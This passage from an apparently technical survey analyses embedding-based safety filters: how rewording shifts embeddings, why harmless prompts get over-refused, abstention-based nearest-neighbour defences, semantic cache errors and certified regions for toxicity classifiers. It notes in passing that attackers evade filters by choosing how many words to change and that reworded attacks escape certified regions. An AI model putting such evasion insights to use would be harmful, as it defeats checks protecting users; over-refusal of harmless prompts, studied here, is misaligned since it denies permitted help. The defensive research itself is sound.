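Word overlap explains much of this. A reversal usually changes a word or two, while a faithful rewrite may replace nearly every word. Across nine embedding setups, Frias found that rewrites moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversals. When both kinds of edit kept the same share of words, the reversal moved it farther in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the two best setups distinguished reversals from rewrites fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. A better embedding may therefore help, but people trying to get past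 a filter choose how many words to change. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of texts per condition.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case with another embedding model. Changing "may" to "may very well" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

Harmless prompts can resemble harmful ones in a language model's hidden states. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) finds that wrongly refused harmless prompts overlap with malicious prompts and deviate from ordinary harmless ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) examines OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models may refuse. In two models, the 1,000 hardest OR-Bench prompts lay closer to harmful prompts than to other harmless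 ones. That comparison used a projection onto a few dimensions, which can make separate groups appear to overlap.

If a harmless prompt lies as close to a harmful exemplar as some harmful prompt does, no distance threshold around that exemplar can block the harmful prompt and allow the harmless one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes this argument for semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new query resembles an old one. It adds that such pairs are common in practice.

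### Abstaining far from the exemplars

If the classes are separated by more than r, a filter can avoid all errors by answering only when the nearest exemplar is within r. It abstains on any other prompt, and the operator decides whether to block the prompt, allow it or send it to a person. Trust the Typical similarly treats prompts unlike its safe exemplars as suspicious.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, show that abstention can help even if a small change to an input moves its embedding a long way. Their attacker can move an embedding any distance, but only along a random line. They prove that if a classifier always answers, the attack succeeds for at least one class with a probability of nearly one half or more. A 1-NN rule that abstains when the nearest exemplar is farther away than a distance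 τ is harder to fool, because the line has to pass within τ of an exemplar from the wrong class. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random line is unlikely to do so if τ is small compared with the distance to that exemplar.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with 512-dimensional embeddings from a network trained on labelled images. For the last two rows, they first removed every exemplar closer than τ to an exemplar of another class.

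| Rule | Wrong without attack | Wrong under attack | Abstains without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 5.6% | 100% | Never |
| 1-NN, τ = 3 | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| 1-NN, τ = 2 | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| 1-NN, τ = 3, exemplars removed | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| 1-NN, τ = 2, exemplars removed | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

This result requires the line to be random, because an attacker who could choose the direction as well as the distance could move the embedding right next to an exemplar of the wrong class.

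How often the filter abstains depends on the inputs it receives. Balcan and colleagues bound the abstention rate for i.i.d. data, assuming that a limited number of balls of radius τ/2 cover most of each class and that each ball contains enough probability mass. A large enough sample then probably includes an exemplar in every ball, which is within τ of any new input in that ball. If deployment inputs fall outside those balls, the bound no longer applies. Shift therefore affects this guarantee too, although it may cause more abstentions instead of more errors.

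*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) shows how much this share can vary. With the same similarity cutoff of 0.97, a cache reused stored answers for 65.6% of queries in a stream of chatbot prompts, 23.2% in a stream of web searches and 0.3% in a mixture of several datasets. Each cache filled up from its own stream, so both the stored examples and the queries differed. High similarity did not guarantee that a stored answer was right, since even with a cutoff of 0.99, 2.6% of all queries in the worst run got a wrong answer.

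Calibrating the cutoff on early data did not solve the problem. Cui and colleagues set the cutoff using the first tenth of a stream so that at most 1% of queries would get a wrong answer. The stream was sorted by class, and the error rate over the whole stream rose to between 11% and 13% as new classes arrived.

An operator can use a random, unlabelled sample of current traffic to estimate the share of prompts within r. But like any check on unlabelled inputs, this cannot detect a policy change that has made some exemplars' labels wrong.

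### Certifying a whole region

Kezins and colleagues certify regions of embedding space instead of single inputs. Their method applies to classifiers that end in a linear head, which computes

z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

from an embedding x and converts z into a score between 0 and 1. The score rises with z, and the classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

The simplest region is a box, in which each coordinate xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. Each term of the sum can be minimised separately, by setting xᵢ to lᵢ if wᵢ is positive and to uᵢ if it is negative. The lowest value of z in the box is therefore

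min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b.

If this worst corner scores above the threshold, so does every point in the box. For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The worst corner is (1, 1), where z = 1 and the score is 0.73, so the certificate holds for the whole box at a threshold of 0.5. If x₂ can go up to 3, the worst corner has z = −1 and a score of 0.27, and the certificate fails.

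Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built boxes around the embeddings of 10,000 toxic texts, using either a single box or one per cluster, and rotated them to fit the data closely. In every configuration, the boxes contained at least one point that the classifier would fail to flag.

A counterexample in a corner may be far from any real embedding. In 4,096 dimensions, the corner of a cube with sides of length 1 is 32 units from the centre, while the middle of each face is half a unit away. But the classifiers also missed some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes. The lowest scores among these texts were 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.48), 0.002 for GPT-2 (threshold 0.37) and 0.003 for Llama (threshold 0.80). A single box around all 10,000 texts was therefore certain to fail, and running the classifiers on those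 texts would have revealed this.

The second kind of region is probabilistic and models the harmful embeddings as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which are bell curves in many dimensions. For a component with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, z follows a bell curve with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, so the probability that z exceeds the threshold has an exact formula. For example, if z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, it has a 91% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0. The "coverage" of a classifier is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the size of each component.

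The table compares coverage with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test texts. The lower threshold is the highest one that would still catch all 100 toxic texts.

| Classifier | Toxic texts caught, standard threshold | Coverage, standard threshold | Coverage, lower threshold | Harmless texts flagged, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |
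| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |

The two thresholds are the same for Llama. BERT's coverage rises from 55% to 100% at the lower threshold, but the classifier then flags more than half of the harmless texts.

Coverage is exact for the fitted mixture, but the method does not bound the difference between that mixture and the real distribution of harmful texts. BERT and GPT-2 caught almost the same share of toxic test texts, yet their coverage differs by 35 points. Coverage is therefore not a certified miss rate, even for texts similar to those used to fit the mixture.

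The boxes may also leave out much of the harm they are meant to represent. When Kezins and colleagues built a single box from 9,900 toxic texts, it contained only 23 of 100 further toxic texts for Llama, compared with 83 for GPT-2. They attribute the difference to Llama spreading harmful texts over a large region, but the number of dimensions can account for much of it. A new text falls outside the box if even one coordinate is beyond the range seen so far, and the probability of this is 2/9,901 for each coordinate. If the coordinates were independent, a box in 4,096 dimensions would contain only about 44% of new texts from the same distribution. In 768 dimensions, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, it would contain about 86%.

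Certifying a region covers only the last step of the classifier. It does not limit how far rewording can move a text's embedding, so a reworded attack may fall outside the region. A point inside the region also need not correspond to any text, and Kezins and colleagues cannot turn their counterexamples back into prompts. Kinds of harm missing from the original examples get no certified region. For example, if the examples are a collection of toxic remarks with no requests for help with weapons or self-harm, no region is certified for those requests.
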